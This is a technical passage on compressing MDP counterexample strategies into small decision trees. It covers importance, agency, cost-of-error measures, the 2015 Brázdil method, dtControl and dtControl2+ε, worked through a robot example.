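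The 2015 remedy treats each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) separately. An exit is a state with an action that can leave the component and whose estimate is at least as high as any other in the component. Brázdil and colleagues add the condition that every maximal end component has an exit, and change the recipe:

- In an exit, the strategy allows only the leaving actions with that highest estimate.
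- In the component's other states, it allows all actions that stay inside. Random moves among these reach an exit sooner or later.

At x = 1 the corrected estimate for fast is 0.42, so fast is the exit action and waiting is no longer allowed. In the two-state example both states are exits, so only left is allowed in s and only right in t. The strategy is now correct, but it no longer has the ties that would have allowed a one-leaf tree. In larger components the strategy depends on randomness, because a tree that fixes one inside action per state could bring the circling back.

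Kinská and colleagues instead allow an action only if it has the best value and some chance of reducing the number of steps to the target. This part of the tool builds on the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues, where ranks serve the same purpose. Under this rule, the system has some chance of reaching the target from any state with a positive value, so in a finite model the probability that it circles among such states forever is zero. Since the allowed actions also preserve the value on average, the probability of reaching the target equals the value.

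In the example, s and t are both one step from the target, so this rule also allows only left in s and right in t. For such cases, the tool can also add "choose uniformly at random" as a separate action when all actions in a state have the same value. A tree with the single leaf "choose at random" is then correct for both states. Allowing both left and right instead would let the tree pick the bad combination.

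Progress matters only when the violating strategy has to reach a target. Suppose a requirement is that the robot reach a charging station with probability at least 0.9. A violating strategy keeps the robot away from the station, and circling forever is enough to do that. For requirements of this kind, the tool therefore allows every action with the best value.

### Importance: where the bad runs go

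A violating strategy may contain thousands of decisions, and a small tree can afford to get some of them wrong. To find out which, Brázdil and colleagues defined the importance of a state s under a strategy ς as

Imp(s) = P(the run visits s | the run reaches a bad state).

Under the strategy fast, fast, slow, the robot crashes with probability 0.21. Every run that crashes passes through positions 0 and 1, so both have importance 1. Only one crashing route, with probability 0.01, passes through position 2, so its importance is 0.01 / 0.21 = 0.048. The unconditional probabilities of visiting the three positions are 1, 0.5 and 0.05. Importance counts only the runs that crash, so a state that the system visits often, but only in runs that end safely, has importance 0.

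Next, they considered what happens if the decisions in all states with importance at most Δ change arbitrarily. They concluded that the probability of reaching a bad state tends to its original value as Δ tends to 0. This is true for an optimal strategy, but for others the probability can end up higher. Under the strategy fast, fast, fast, no run that crashes passes through position 2, so its importance is 0. The robot still gets there with probability 0.05, and changing its decision there to slow raises the crash probability from 0.20 to 0.21. This increase doesn't invalidate a counterexample, but it would matter to someone applying the measure to a learned policy, since a state where the policy currently behaves safely can have importance 0 and still be dangerous if the decision there changes.

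The limit does not specify how small Δ has to be. Crashing runs that avoid the changed states keep their probability, so the loss is at most the old crash probability times the sum of the changed states' importances. For position 2 this bound is 0.21 × 0.048 = 0.01, which is exactly the loss from going fast there. But many small importances can add up. Suppose each run enters one of 1,000 equally likely states, where one action crashes and the other is safe. Under the strategy that always crashes, each of these states has importance 0.001. A threshold of 0.001 then discards all 1,000 decisions, and the crash probability can drop from 1 to 0. Brázdil and colleagues suggest finding a suitable Δ by trial and error, because the known general bound is too cautious for large models.

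In practice they estimate importance by simulating runs under the strategy until 10,000 of them have reached a bad state, then counting how many of those 10,000 visited each state. For the robot, the counts would be 10,000, 10,000 and about 476. A program then learns the tree, using these counts as weights. On each of their five models, the tree learned this way had at most two more nodes than the smallest tree from any weighting they tried.

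When the bad state is rare, most simulated runs never reach it and are wasted. In the zeroconf model, where the highest probability of reaching it is 0.009, collecting 10,000 bad runs takes about 1.1 million simulations. The sample can also miss a state. A state with importance 0.0001 is absent from 10,000 bad runs with probability 0.37, and the learner then treats its decision as irrelevant. Kinská and colleagues therefore give every unvisited state a weight of one millionth in their simulation-based weighting.

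### Agency and cost of error: how much a choice can change

A state can have high importance without offering a real choice. If the robot had only one possible action at x = 0, that position would still have importance 1. Two other measures compare the available choices and do not depend on a particular strategy.

The agency of a state is the highest probability of reaching a bad state from there minus the lowest. At each of the robot's positions some strategy avoids every crash, so the lowest probability is 0 and agency equals the value (0.21, 0.42 and 0.20). The idea comes from work on accountability. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues wanted to judge after an accident whether a machine had acted as if it were aiming for the harm. They reasoned that a machine's behaviour is poor evidence of this if the machine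 could hardly have influenced the result. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the definition from reaching a set of states to any temporal-logic formula.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also score the policy itself. Their intention quotient is

(p − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where p is the policy's own probability of reaching the bad states from s. It is 1 for a policy that does the most to bring the event about and 0 for one that does the least. The learned policy from the first section, slow, fast, fast, scores 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19 at x = 0, 0.40 / 0.42 = 0.95 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. So the policy as a whole is safe, yet at x = 1 it behaves almost as badly as possible. For a whole run, they average the scores with agency as the weight, which gives 0.70 for the run 0, 1, crash.

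Both numbers depend on which strategies count as alternatives. In their traffic example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude cars that drive unreasonably slowly, because almost any car seems reckless compared with one that never moves. If we exclude going slow at x = 1, perhaps because the robot would block the road, the lowest crash probability there rises from 0 to 0.40 and the agency falls from 0.42 to 0.02.

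Cost of error, which Kinská and colleagues use as one way to weight states, is narrower. It is the highest V(s, a) in a state minus the lowest, so it measures the effect of one wrong choice followed by optimal play. The robot's numbers are:

- at x = 0, 0.21 − 0.042 = 0.168;
- at x = 1, 0.42 − 0 = 0.42;
- at x = 2, 0.20 − 0 = 0.20.

This is only an approximation if the system can return to the same state, since it may then repeat the mistake. If the robot could only go fast or wait at x = 1, both actions would have value 0.42 and the cost of error would be 0, even though always waiting would prevent all crashes. Computing an exact figure could require a separate model-checking run for every state.

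### Which decisions one can safely drop

Kinská and colleagues use four tests to remove states before they learn a tree. A tree may then do anything at all in a removed state. They proved that every strategy that agrees with the remaining decisions is ε-optimal, provided that the allowed actions satisfy the progress rule. A state can go if it passes any one of these tests:

- All of its actions are allowed. This includes every state that has only one action.
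- Its agency is below ε.
- Another state dominates it, which means that the system gets from the first state to the second with probability 1 under every strategy. Suppose that the robot first had to leave a garage by one of two doors and both led to x = 0. Position 0 would dominate the garage, and the choice of door would not matter.
- It is unreachable from the initial state under every strategy that the allowed actions permit.

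No test makes another redundant. The garage has an agency of 0.21 because the robot has yet to make any of its choices, so the agency test would keep it even though position 0 dominates it. A state where every action leads to a crash with probability 0.5 and a safe stop otherwise has agency 0, so the agency test would remove it even though no other state dominates it.

The total error from removing many low-agency states stays below ε, whereas with importance the errors add up. Once a run enters its first removed state, whatever the strategy does from there on, including in other removed states, changes the probability of reaching a bad state by less than ε, because agency covers all later choices. Averaging over the possible first removed states therefore gives a total error below ε.

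Cost of error has no such property. For example, suppose 100 positions lie in a row with a crash at the end. At each position, one action always moves on, and the other moves on with probability 0.99 and otherwise stops safely. The value is 1 everywhere and each cost of error is 0.01, but a strategy that errs at every position crashes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Filtering by agency with ε = 0.015 would remove only the last position. This is a good reason to use cost of error as a weight in learning rather than as grounds for deletion.

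The guarantee makes the tests conservative, so they can keep positions that could safely be ignored. With the bound at 0.15, the robot has 0.06 to spare, and a wrong decision at x = 2 changes the overall probability by only 0.01. Yet none of the four tests removes that position, because its agency of 0.20 does not reflect how rarely the robot gets there. To ignore position 2, a tree learner has to proceed without the guarantee and compute the resulting probability afterwards, as the dtControl2+ε tool does.

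Over 38 benchmark models, the tests together removed all but less than 1% of the states on average. Agency removed about 8% with ε = 0 and hardly more with ε = 0.01, so in most of the states it removed, the choice of action made no difference at all. Keeping tied actions instead of picking one action per state raised the share of states that passed the test that all actions are allowed from 31% to 63%. It also lowered the share of unreachable states from 59% to 38%, because the extra actions lead to more states. (The percentages overlap, since a state can pass several tests.) The best results came from keeping ties but dropping actions that lead outside the states the original strategy can reach, which left only about 0.1% of the states.

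### Why the rankings differ

Here are the robot's numbers side by side, with importance and the probability of a visit taken under fast, fast, slow:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1 | 1 | 0.048 |
| Agency | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Cost of error | 0.168 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a visit × cost of error | 0.168 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Position 1 ranks first, or ties for first, in every row, but the comparison between positions 0 and 2 depends on the measure. Position 0 has about twenty times the importance of position 2, their agency is almost equal, and position 2 has the higher cost of error.

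Importance identifies the states a run is likely to have passed through if the system fails, so it suits a tree meant to describe typical failures. Agency measures how much the decisions from a state onward can still change the outcome. It is high at x = 0, even though part of that influence comes from decisions at positions 1 and 2. Cost of error measures how much depends on the single choice made at a state, once the run has reached it. At x = 0 it is lower than agency because a robot that goes slow there can still reach x = 1 and crash.

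Agency and cost of error are calculated assuming the system has already reached the state. To find how much a single wrong decision changes the overall crash probability, we also multiply by the probability of reaching that state. In a model without loops, the product in the last row is exactly how much the crash probability would fall if the strategy took the safest action in that state alone. "Always go fast" is an acceptable summary of the robot's worst strategy because the only decision the summary gets wrong changes the crash probability by 0.01.

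### Responsibility and causality

Other researchers ask which states are responsible for a failure. They often use the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each player with the average amount it adds to a joint result over all orders in which the players could join. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) applies it to one recorded violating run in a system without randomness. The players are states, and a set of states succeeds if free choices in those states are enough to prevent the violation while the rest of the run stays as recorded. A state has positive responsibility if and only if adding it to some unsuccessful set makes that set succeed.

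The same idea applies to the robot. We start from fast, fast, slow and let some positions switch to safer actions. Freeing position 1 alone removes the whole crash probability of 0.21, freeing position 0 alone removes 0.168, and freeing position 2 alone removes 0.01. Averaging over all six orders gives shares of 0.083 for position 0, 0.124 for position 1 and 0.004 for position 2. The ranking is the same as in the last row of the table, but these shares add up to 0.21 (apart from rounding), so each can be read as that position's contribution to the crash probability. However, a direct calculation goes through all subsets of states, and their number doubles with each additional state.

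In *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) studied Markov chains whose probabilities contain adjustable parameters. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether a player's share of responsibility, measured by a continuous version of the Shapley value, reaches a given level. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that memoryless strategies correspond to settings of such parameters, so the result is also relevant to MDPs. The 2026 paper assigns responsibility to whole agents, which is of little help in choosing between the decisions of a single strategy.

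A stricter approach is to test whether a state is a cause of the failure. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) and its longer version, *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022), build on the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. A single state c is a cause if, under every strategy that can reach c, a bad state is more likely given a visit to c than it is overall. A program can check this in polynomial time. Position 1 fails the test because a robot that always goes slow there never crashes, so under that strategy visiting the position doesn't raise the probability of a crash. The test finds states that are dangerous whatever the strategy does, so it can miss states that are dangerous only because of the strategy's choices, and those choices are the reason to study a violating strategy.

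Fixing the strategy makes the comparison more informative. Under the strategy "fast, fast, slow", a visit to position 1 raises the crash probability from 0.21 to 0.42, while a visit to position 2 lowers it slightly, to 0.20. Under the learned policy ("slow, fast, fast"), a visit to position 1 raises the crash probability from 0.04 to 0.40.

All of these calculations need the transition probabilities. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks the states of a learned policy without them, using a debugging technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. In ordinary software, this technique scores each line of a program by how often it runs in failing tests compared with passing ones. To test the ranking, the researchers built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take a default action everywhere else. The pruned policies performed about as well as the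 originals. The scores depend on the default action and on the criterion for passing or failing a run. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) ranks groups of states instead, on the grounds that scores for single states are a less accurate guide to which decisions matter.

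## Learning a small tree from weighted decisions

Brázdil and colleagues turn a violating strategy into a tree using a standard machine-learning program for building decision trees. Such programs usually learn from examples such as patient records with known diagnoses, and the resulting tree predicts the diagnosis of new patients. Here the examples are the strategy's decisions. The higher a state's importance, which is the share of bad runs that visit it, the more often its decision appears among the examples.

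### The 2015 algorithm

The algorithm starts from a liberal strategy, which may allow several actions in a state.

1. Simulate the system under the strategy until 10,000 runs have reached a bad state. Stop each run when it reaches a bad state or can no longer reach one.
2. For each state, count how many of those 10,000 runs visited it.
3. For each action available in the state, put the pair of state and action into a training list, repeated as often as the count. Mark the pair "good" if the strategy allows the action and "bad" if it does not.
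4. Grow a tree, starting with the whole list at the root. If all examples at a node have the same mark, make the node a leaf with that mark. Otherwise pick the test that best separates good from bad, divide the examples between two child nodes, and repeat this step for each child.
5. Prune the tree by merging every leaf that holds fewer than M examples with its siblings.
6. Compute how often the tree's strategy reaches a bad state, and compare this with the optimal probability. Search for the largest M that keeps the relative error at or below 1%.

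Step 4 is the ID3 algorithm, and the pruning comes from its successor, C4.5. Brázdil and colleagues used the version of C4.5 in Weka, a machine-learning package. Each test in the tree either compares a state variable with a constant, as in x ≤ 1, or checks whether the action is a particular one. A larger M never gives a larger tree, so they could find the right M by binary search. Weka's second pruning parameter had little effect on tree size, so they kept it fixed.

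### Choosing a test by entropy

The learner measures how mixed a set of examples is by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of examples with label a. The entropy is 0 if all labels agree and 1 bit if two labels are equally common. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their sizes. The learner picks the test with the highest gain.

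The robot shows the effect of the weights. For simplicity, each state here has a single label, the action to take, as in the tools that followed the 2015 paper. Under the strategy fast, fast, slow, 1,000 crashing runs give these examples:

| Position | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | fast | 1,000 |
| x = 1 | fast | 1,000 |
| x = 2 | slow | about 48 |

The label "slow" has a share of 48 / 2,048 = 0.023, so the entropy is about 0.16 bit. Without weights, "slow" would be one label in three and the entropy would be 0.92 bit. By weight, almost all the examples have the same label before the first split.

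Two tests are possible. Testing x ≤ 1 separates the labels completely and gains the full 0.16 bit. Testing x ≤ 0 leaves positions 1 and 2 together and gains only 0.02 bit. The learner therefore chooses x ≤ 1, and the tree has three nodes: the test and the leaves "fast" and "slow".

The leaf "slow" holds 48 examples, so any minimum leaf size above 48 removes it. The merged leaf takes the label with the greater weight, "fast" by 2,000 to 48, and the tree shrinks to "always fast". This strategy crashes with probability 0.20 instead of 0.21, a relative error of 4.8%. The 2015 search would reject it for exceeding the 1% limit and keep the three-node tree, even though 0.20 still violates the bound of 0.15. The limit is relative to the optimal probability, regardless of how far that probability lies above the bound.

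Pruning by leaf size is safer than discarding every state whose importance is below a threshold, because the weights in a leaf add up. In the previous section's example, each run enters one of 1,000 equally likely states, and a threshold of 0.001 discards every decision. With 10,000 crashing runs, each state has a weight of about 10. If the same action causes the crash in all of them, they share one leaf with a weight of 10,000, which is not pruned. But if the fatal action varies from state to state without any pattern, the leaves are tiny, and pruning them can still remove much of the crash probability.

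### Two ways to encode a strategy

Kinská and colleagues point out that the 2015 trees classify state-action pairs, whereas dtControl and its successors map each state to an action. This difference affects a tree's shape and size.

In the 2015 encoding, the robot's 1,000 crashing runs yield 4,096 examples, because each position contributes one example for each action, fast and slow. Half are good and half are bad, so the entropy is 1 bit. A test on x gains nothing at the root, since at every position one action is good and the other is bad. The learner first tests whether the action is fast, which gains 0.84 bit, and then tests x ≤ 1 on both branches. The tree has seven nodes, compared with three in the later encoding. Pruning with M above 48 reduces these counts to three and one, so node counts from the two encodings are not directly comparable.

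The 2015 encoding suits liberal strategies, because any number of actions can be good in the same state. A tree with the single leaf "good" allows every action. If a tree marks all available actions in a state as bad, the strategy may take any of them. In the later encoding, a leaf must name either one action or a set of actions, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional action. But the later tree is easier to follow, because a reader traces one path from the root to find the action, whereas with a 2015 tree the reader has to check each action separately.

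### Tree sizes in the 2015 experiments

Brázdil and colleagues tested the method on four models from PRISM's benchmark collection, one of them in two sizes. They took strategies from PRISM's value iteration and from BRTDP, the simulation-based search that explores only part of a model. In the table, "list" is the number of states for which the strategy records a decision, and "diagram" is the number of nodes in a binary decision diagram of the same strategy.

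| Model and number of states | Strategy from | List | Diagram | Tree | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire, 481,136 | value iteration | 479,834 | 4,233 | 1 | 0.000% |
| | BRTDP | 766 | 4,763 | 1 | 0.000% |
| investor, 35,893 | value iteration | 28,151 | 783 | 27 | 0.886% |
| | BRTDP | 21,931 | 2,780 | 35 | 0.836% |
| mer, 1,773,664 | BRTDP | 1,887 | 619 | 17 | 0.000% |
| mer enlarged, about 10¹³ | BRTDP | 1,894 | 646 | 19 | 0.692% |
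| zeroconf, 89,586 | value iteration | 60,463 | 409 | 7 | 0.106% |
| | BRTDP | 1,630 | 905 | 7 | 0.235% |

(The paper calls the smaller mer model "mer_17M", which suggests about 17 million states rather than the 1.77 million it prints.)

Value iteration ran out of memory on both mer models, with a 10 GB limit. The enlarged model is too big to build, so Brázdil and colleagues estimated its size from how the number of states grows with one of the model's parameters. BRTDP still found a strategy for it with 1,894 recorded decisions, which the learner reduced to a tree of 19 nodes. Making the model millions of times larger added only seven decisions and two nodes, because the route to the error hardly changed.

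Only mer and zeroconf have an error as the target. In firewire the target is the successful election of a leader, and in investor it is a profitable sale. The calculation is the same, but firewire and investor are tests of compression rather than examples of debugging.

The diagrams are 29 to several thousand times as large as the trees, partly because of the encoding in bits, which gives firewire more than six diagram nodes for each state in the BRTDP list. On all three models with both kinds of strategy, BRTDP has the shorter list but the larger diagram, presumably because a scattered selection of states has less regularity to exploit than nearly the whole model.

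However, the comparison favours the trees, because a diagram has to reproduce every recorded decision, while a tree may ignore some as long as the probability stays within 1% of the optimum. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a better data structure from the benefit of allowing mistakes. Later experiments with exact trees do separate the two, and the trees' advantage is smaller.

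### The size below which the error jumps

Brázdil and colleagues also plotted relative error against tree size for the mer model. Above a certain size, the error is around 1%, and below that size it rises quickly. They saw the same pattern in all their examples, so they set the error limit at 1% and searched for the smallest tree that meets it.

The robot example may explain the jump. Getting position 2 wrong removes only 4.8% of the crash probability, but going slow at position 1 removes all of it. Shrinking a tree has little effect on the error probability as long as few bad runs depend on the decisions that are dropped. Once only decisions on the main route to the error remain, dropping another can leave a strategy that is no longer a counterexample.

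### Which weights help

To justify weighting by importance, Brázdil and colleagues compared it with five alternatives. The table gives the smallest tree they obtained from either kind of strategy.

| Weight of a state | firewire | investor | mer | mer enlarged | zeroconf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad runs that visit it (importance) | 1 | 27 | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Share of all runs that visit it | 1 | 25 | 33 | 23 | 7 |
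| Average number of visits in bad runs | 1 | 31 | 17 | 23 | 7 |
| Average number of visits in all runs | 1 | 35 | 29 | 37 | 7 |
| 1 if any bad run visits it | 1 | 37 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 if any run visits it | 1 | 37 | none | none | 17 |

Weighting states by importance is never far from the best, but much of the benefit comes from leaving out states that no bad run visits. With that restriction and equal weights, the trees are nearly as small as with importance on every model except investor. With neither the restriction nor the weights, the method produced no tree for the two mer models. These results cover only five models, and several of the differences are only two nodes, so they support little more than using importance as a sensible default.

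The results also depend on chance, because the weights come from simulation. *Experimental part of CAV 2015 publication* (Fellner, 2015) archives an executable version of the program with scripts that reproduce the published data "if run often enough". Kinská and colleagues describe the original code as unavailable, so they wrote their own version and tried it on 38 models. Its trees were sometimes worse than optimal by more than the permitted ε, since the simulation can miss an important state, and they were always larger than the best trees from the new tool that Kinská and colleagues built.

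### Why overfitting is not a concern

Brázdil and colleagues do not regard overfitting as a problem, because the tree's purpose is to reproduce a strategy, which contains no noise. In ordinary machine learning, a tree that reproduces its training data perfectly may have memorised noise and do badly on new cases, so practitioners stop growing it early or prune it to help it generalise. A tree that memorises every decision of a strategy is correct but too large to read, so Brázdil and colleagues prune only to make it smaller.

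This argument holds fully only if the training data include every state where the decision matters. The 2015 method samples its data, so the tree also generalises to states outside the sample, and it may do so badly. Step 6 of the algorithm guards against this by computing the probability for the tree's own strategy instead of measuring agreement with the training list.

### Trees that reproduce every safe decision

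A wrong decision in a counterexample makes the error a little less likely, but in a controller meant for use it can cause a crash. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, adapted the method to such controllers. They worked with models that include continuous quantities such as speed, and with strategies from UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that computes which actions are safe in each situation and then optimises among them.

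In the trees of Ashok and colleagues, a leaf allows only "pure" actions, meaning those that are safe in every situation the leaf covers. Suppose a leaf covers ten situations, and braking is safe in all ten, holding speed in eight, and accelerating in one. This leaf allows only braking. A majority vote would also allow holding speed, which is unsafe in two of the ten situations.

A tree can still shrink if the strategy allows several actions. When one leaf allows only braking and its sibling allows braking or holding speed, the two can merge into a leaf that allows only braking. Every remaining decision is safe, but the controller has less freedom to pursue its other goals. In the main example, where a car should follow another as closely as is safe, the full tree had 2,713 nodes. Two rounds of merging and a rule against splitting nodes with fewer than ten examples reduced this to 1,249, but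 increased the accumulated distance to the car in front by 60%.

All their exact trees were smaller than the best of 40 decision diagrams, each built from a different initial order of variables:

| Model | Entries that involve a decision | Best diagram | Exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 304,752 | 3,470 | 2,713 |
| Two water tanks | 23,182 | 65 | 1 |
| Heating for two rooms | 509,715 | 16,370 | 487 |

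For the car, the tree is only about a fifth smaller than the diagram. The tree for the water tanks has a single node because the two structures treat impossible inputs differently. A diagram must assign yes or no to every string of bits, including strings that represent no valid state or action. Those strings are never in the tree learner's training data, so the tree can give either answer for them.

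### dtControl and the choice between equally good actions

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) turned the exact approach into a general tool, *dtControl*. It splits until every leaf has zero entropy, which they call "perfect fitting". If a controller allows several actions in a state, the tool can preserve all the choices by treating each set of actions as a separate label. It can also pick one allowed action per state, and how it picks greatly affects the size of the tree.

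Their technique, MaxFreq, makes the choice while the tree is growing. At each node it counts how often every action occurs among the remaining states, and for each state it keeps the allowed action with the highest count. After a split it counts again in each part, so the choices adapt to the shape of the tree. The following table compares the number of nodes:

| Controller | States | All choices kept | Random choice | MaxFreq | Diagram |
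|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 382,737 | 3 | 1,815 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 454,587 | 229 | 2,313 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 42,155 | 7 | 1,012 |
| Truck and trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | not finished | 43,195 | 10,574 |

Choosing randomly among tied actions destroys the regularity that a small tree needs, and the resulting trees can have more nodes than the controller has states. This strongly supports keeping all tied actions until the learner can choose among them, as the 2015 method did with liberal strategies.

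The table also weakens the general case against decision diagrams. For five of the study's ten controllers, the diagram was smaller than the exact tree with simple tests. The tree was smaller for three, and the diagram computation did not finish within three hours for the other two. Trees are clearly smaller when they may drop choices or decisions, but not reliably so when they have to preserve everything.

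A tree can also be small because it discards what made the strategy interesting. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, note that the three-node cruise controller brakes until the car reaches its minimum speed, which is safe but doesn't try to stay close to the car in front. A tree of 11 nodes preserved every safe choice by using formulas from the physics of braking in its tests, but a person had to supply them.

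### dtControl 2 on probabilistic models

dtControl 2, the 2021 version, also reads strategies from PRISM and Storm, so it applies directly to MDPs. Models of protocols often have variables whose values have no natural order, such as a process state that can be "idle", "waiting" or "sending". If a program numbers these values 0, 1 and 2, a test such as "state ≤ 1" depends on an arbitrary order. dtControl 2 can split on the values themselves and group those that lead to similar decisions.

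It also improves how the learner handles sets of actions. Suppose the allowed sets in three states are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {x, y}. Ordinary entropy treats these as three unrelated labels, so it does not favour grouping the first two states, although a leaf with action a would suit both. Ashok and colleagues replaced it with a measure that scores each action separately and so favours grouping states whose sets overlap. On the helicopter controller, this reduced the smallest tree from 221 nodes to 123.

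They then compared trees with decision diagrams on 19 strategies that Storm had computed for probabilistic models. Storm exports only one action per state, so the trees could not benefit from ties. According to the sizes in their table, the tree was the smallest representation on 14 models (they report 13 in the text), the diagram on three, and the plain list of states on two. On a model of the Ethernet access protocol with 7,472 states, the tree had 103 nodes and the diagram 1,059. On a mutual exclusion protocol with 303,427 states, the tree had 150,341 nodes and the diagram 50,128.

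The trees are this large because the tool represents the exported strategy exactly. It adds nodes to cover every state, however rarely a run reaches it, and does not use the importance weights of 2015. A tree with 150,341 nodes may save memory, but it is too large for anyone to use as an explanation.

### Merging repeated parts of a tree

A decision diagram can store a sequence of tests once and point to it from every place that needs it, while a tree has to repeat the sequence each time. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff et al., 2025) combines this sharing with the readable tests of a tree.

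They first learn an exact tree with dtControl and collect its tests, such as x > 0 and x > 2. They then treat each test as a yes-or-no variable and build an ordinary decision diagram over these variables, which merges identical parts automatically. Three further steps reduce the size:

- Reordering the tests, since a diagram must apply them in the same order on every path.
- Removing contradictory branches. If x > 2 has already come out true, the branch where x > 0 is false can never occur.
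- Choosing whatever answer saves most nodes for inputs that the original strategy does not cover.

The fixed order can be costly at first. For the mutual exclusion protocol, the tree's 85,685 tests became 1,304,402 in the first diagram. Reordering reduced this to 496,033, removing contradictions to 73,139, and the last step to 72,192. (These counts leave out the leaves, so they are lower than dtControl's.)

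Over 25 controllers, the new diagrams were on average 77% smaller than diagrams over bits and 16% smaller than trees. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the new diagrams closed 88% of the gap in size between ordinary diagrams and trees, excluding three cases where the tree was larger than the ordinary diagram. But most of the 16% comes from the ten-room heating controller, where the number of tests fell from 8,648 to 344. Without that case, the new diagrams were about 4% smaller than trees on average. On the 19 strategies from Storm, which are the closest to the counterexamples of 2015, they were no smaller than trees on average.

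Shared nodes become more common in the diagrams as models grow. For a protocol that passes tokens around a ring of processes, the diagrams for the smallest rings had no shared nodes. With 17 processes, more than 80% of the nodes had at least two parents, but the diagram still had 34,572 nodes, far too many for a person to read.

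## Making the tree smaller without losing the violation

A simplified tree is still a counterexample if its own strategy reaches a bad state with a probability above the bound, however much it differs from the original strategy. "Always fast" reaches a bad state with probability 0.20, so it refutes the robot's bound of 0.15 but would not refute a bound of 0.205. The model would violate that higher bound too, because its maximum probability is 0.21, but showing this requires the larger tree with the test x ≤ 1.

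### How much error the bound allows

Let v be the value of the initial state and λ the bound. An ε-optimal tree reaches a bad state with probability at least v − ε, so it is certain to violate the bound if

ε < v − λ.

The inequality has to be strict, because a tree that loses exactly v − λ could end up at λ, which the requirement permits. For the robot, v − λ is 0.06 when the bound λ is 0.15, and 0.005 when it is 0.205. "Always fast" loses 0.01, which is acceptable in the first case but too much in the second.

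A tree can fail this condition and still be a counterexample. "Always fast" is not 0.005-optimal, yet it violates the bound of 0.15. The condition is useful before the tree is built, for setting how much error a tool may introduce. Once the tree exists, one can compute its probability and compare it with λ directly.

Errors from different stages add up. If the search for a strategy stops 0.04 below the value and the tree loses another 0.03, the total, 0.07, exceeds the robot's allowance of 0.06. In dtControl2+ε, Kinská and colleagues therefore start from an optimal strategy and use the whole allowance to simplify it.

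An absolute ε can be too loose when the bad event is rare. In the zeroconf model, the highest probability of an error is 0.009. With ε = 0.01, a tree is ε-optimal if it reaches the error with probability at least −0.001, so every tree qualifies, including one that never causes an error. The pruning procedure in dtControl2+ε returns a trivial tree whenever the value is below ε. This tree meets the definition of ε-optimality but is useless as a counterexample. If the requirement for zeroconf were "at most 0.005", ε would have to be below 0.004 to guarantee a violation.

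The 2015 method avoids this problem by limiting the relative error to 1%, so its tree for zeroconf must reach the error with probability at least 0.0089. But a fixed relative limit also does not depend on the bound. A counterexample still violates the bound λ if its relative error is below 1 − λ/v, which for the robot is 29% with a bound of 0.15 and 2.4% with a bound of 0.205.

### How dtControl2+ε builds a tree

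The user supplies a model, a property and an ε, and the tool proceeds as follows:

1. The model checker Storm builds the MDP and computes its value and an optimal strategy.
2. The tool lists the allowed actions in each state. The list can contain only the optimal strategy's own action, or every action that keeps the best value and makes progress towards the target. A third option takes the longer list and drops actions that leave the states the optimal strategy can reach.
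3. It removes states where the decision cannot matter, using agency and the other three tests described earlier.
4. It collects possible tests for the tree from the state variables and from the model's source code.
5. It grows a tree and stops splitting once the examples at a node are sufficiently uniform.
6. Storm computes the value of the finished tree. If the tree is more than ε from the optimum, the tool returns to step 5 with a stricter stopping rule.
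7. The tool prunes the tree and has Storm check every candidate.

After step 3, any tree that agrees with the remaining decisions is ε-optimal. Steps 5 and 7 may override some of those decisions, so the guarantee then depends on checking the tree with Storm.

The tests from the source code are the conditions of PRISM commands. The robot's command for going fast at position 1 applies only if x = 1, so "x = 1" becomes a possible test. In larger models, a condition may combine several variables in a way that matters to the system's behaviour. Users of dtControl 2 had to supply such formulas themselves. Such a test can replace several simple comparisons, but it is harder to read, so a tree with fewer nodes is not always easier to understand.

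#### Stopping early

The robot example shows how step 5 works. Under the strategy fast, fast, slow, 1,000 simulated runs visit the three positions about 1,000, 500 and 50 times. If the tool uses these counts as weights, "slow" has a share of 50 / 1,550 and the entropy at the root is 0.21 bit. The tool makes a node a leaf if its entropy is below a threshold, which starts at 0.5, so the root becomes a leaf. For each action, the tool adds up the weights of the states that allow it, then labels the leaf with the action that has the largest total. The totals are 1,500 for fast and 50 for slow, so the tree is "always fast".

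This tree passes Storm's check with ε = 0.05, since 0.20 is within 0.05 of 0.21, but fails with ε = 0.004. In that case, the tool lowers the threshold to 0.4 and then to 0.3, and gets the same tree each time. At 0.2 the root is no longer uniform enough, so the tool splits on x ≤ 1 and gets the three-node tree, which is optimal. At a threshold of 0 the tree would reproduce every remaining decision, so the tool never needs more than six attempts.

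#### Greedy pruning

If the tool gives all three positions equal weight, the entropy at the root is 0.92 bit and the tool builds the three-node tree immediately. Pruning can still shorten this tree. For each test whose two branches both end in leaves, the tool makes a copy of the tree with a single leaf in place of the test, and Storm computes the copy's value. If any copy's value is within ε of the optimum, the tool keeps the one that loses the least value and repeats the procedure. The robot's tree has only one test. Replacing it with a leaf gives "always fast" again, which the tool accepts for ε = 0.05 and rejects for ε = 0.004.

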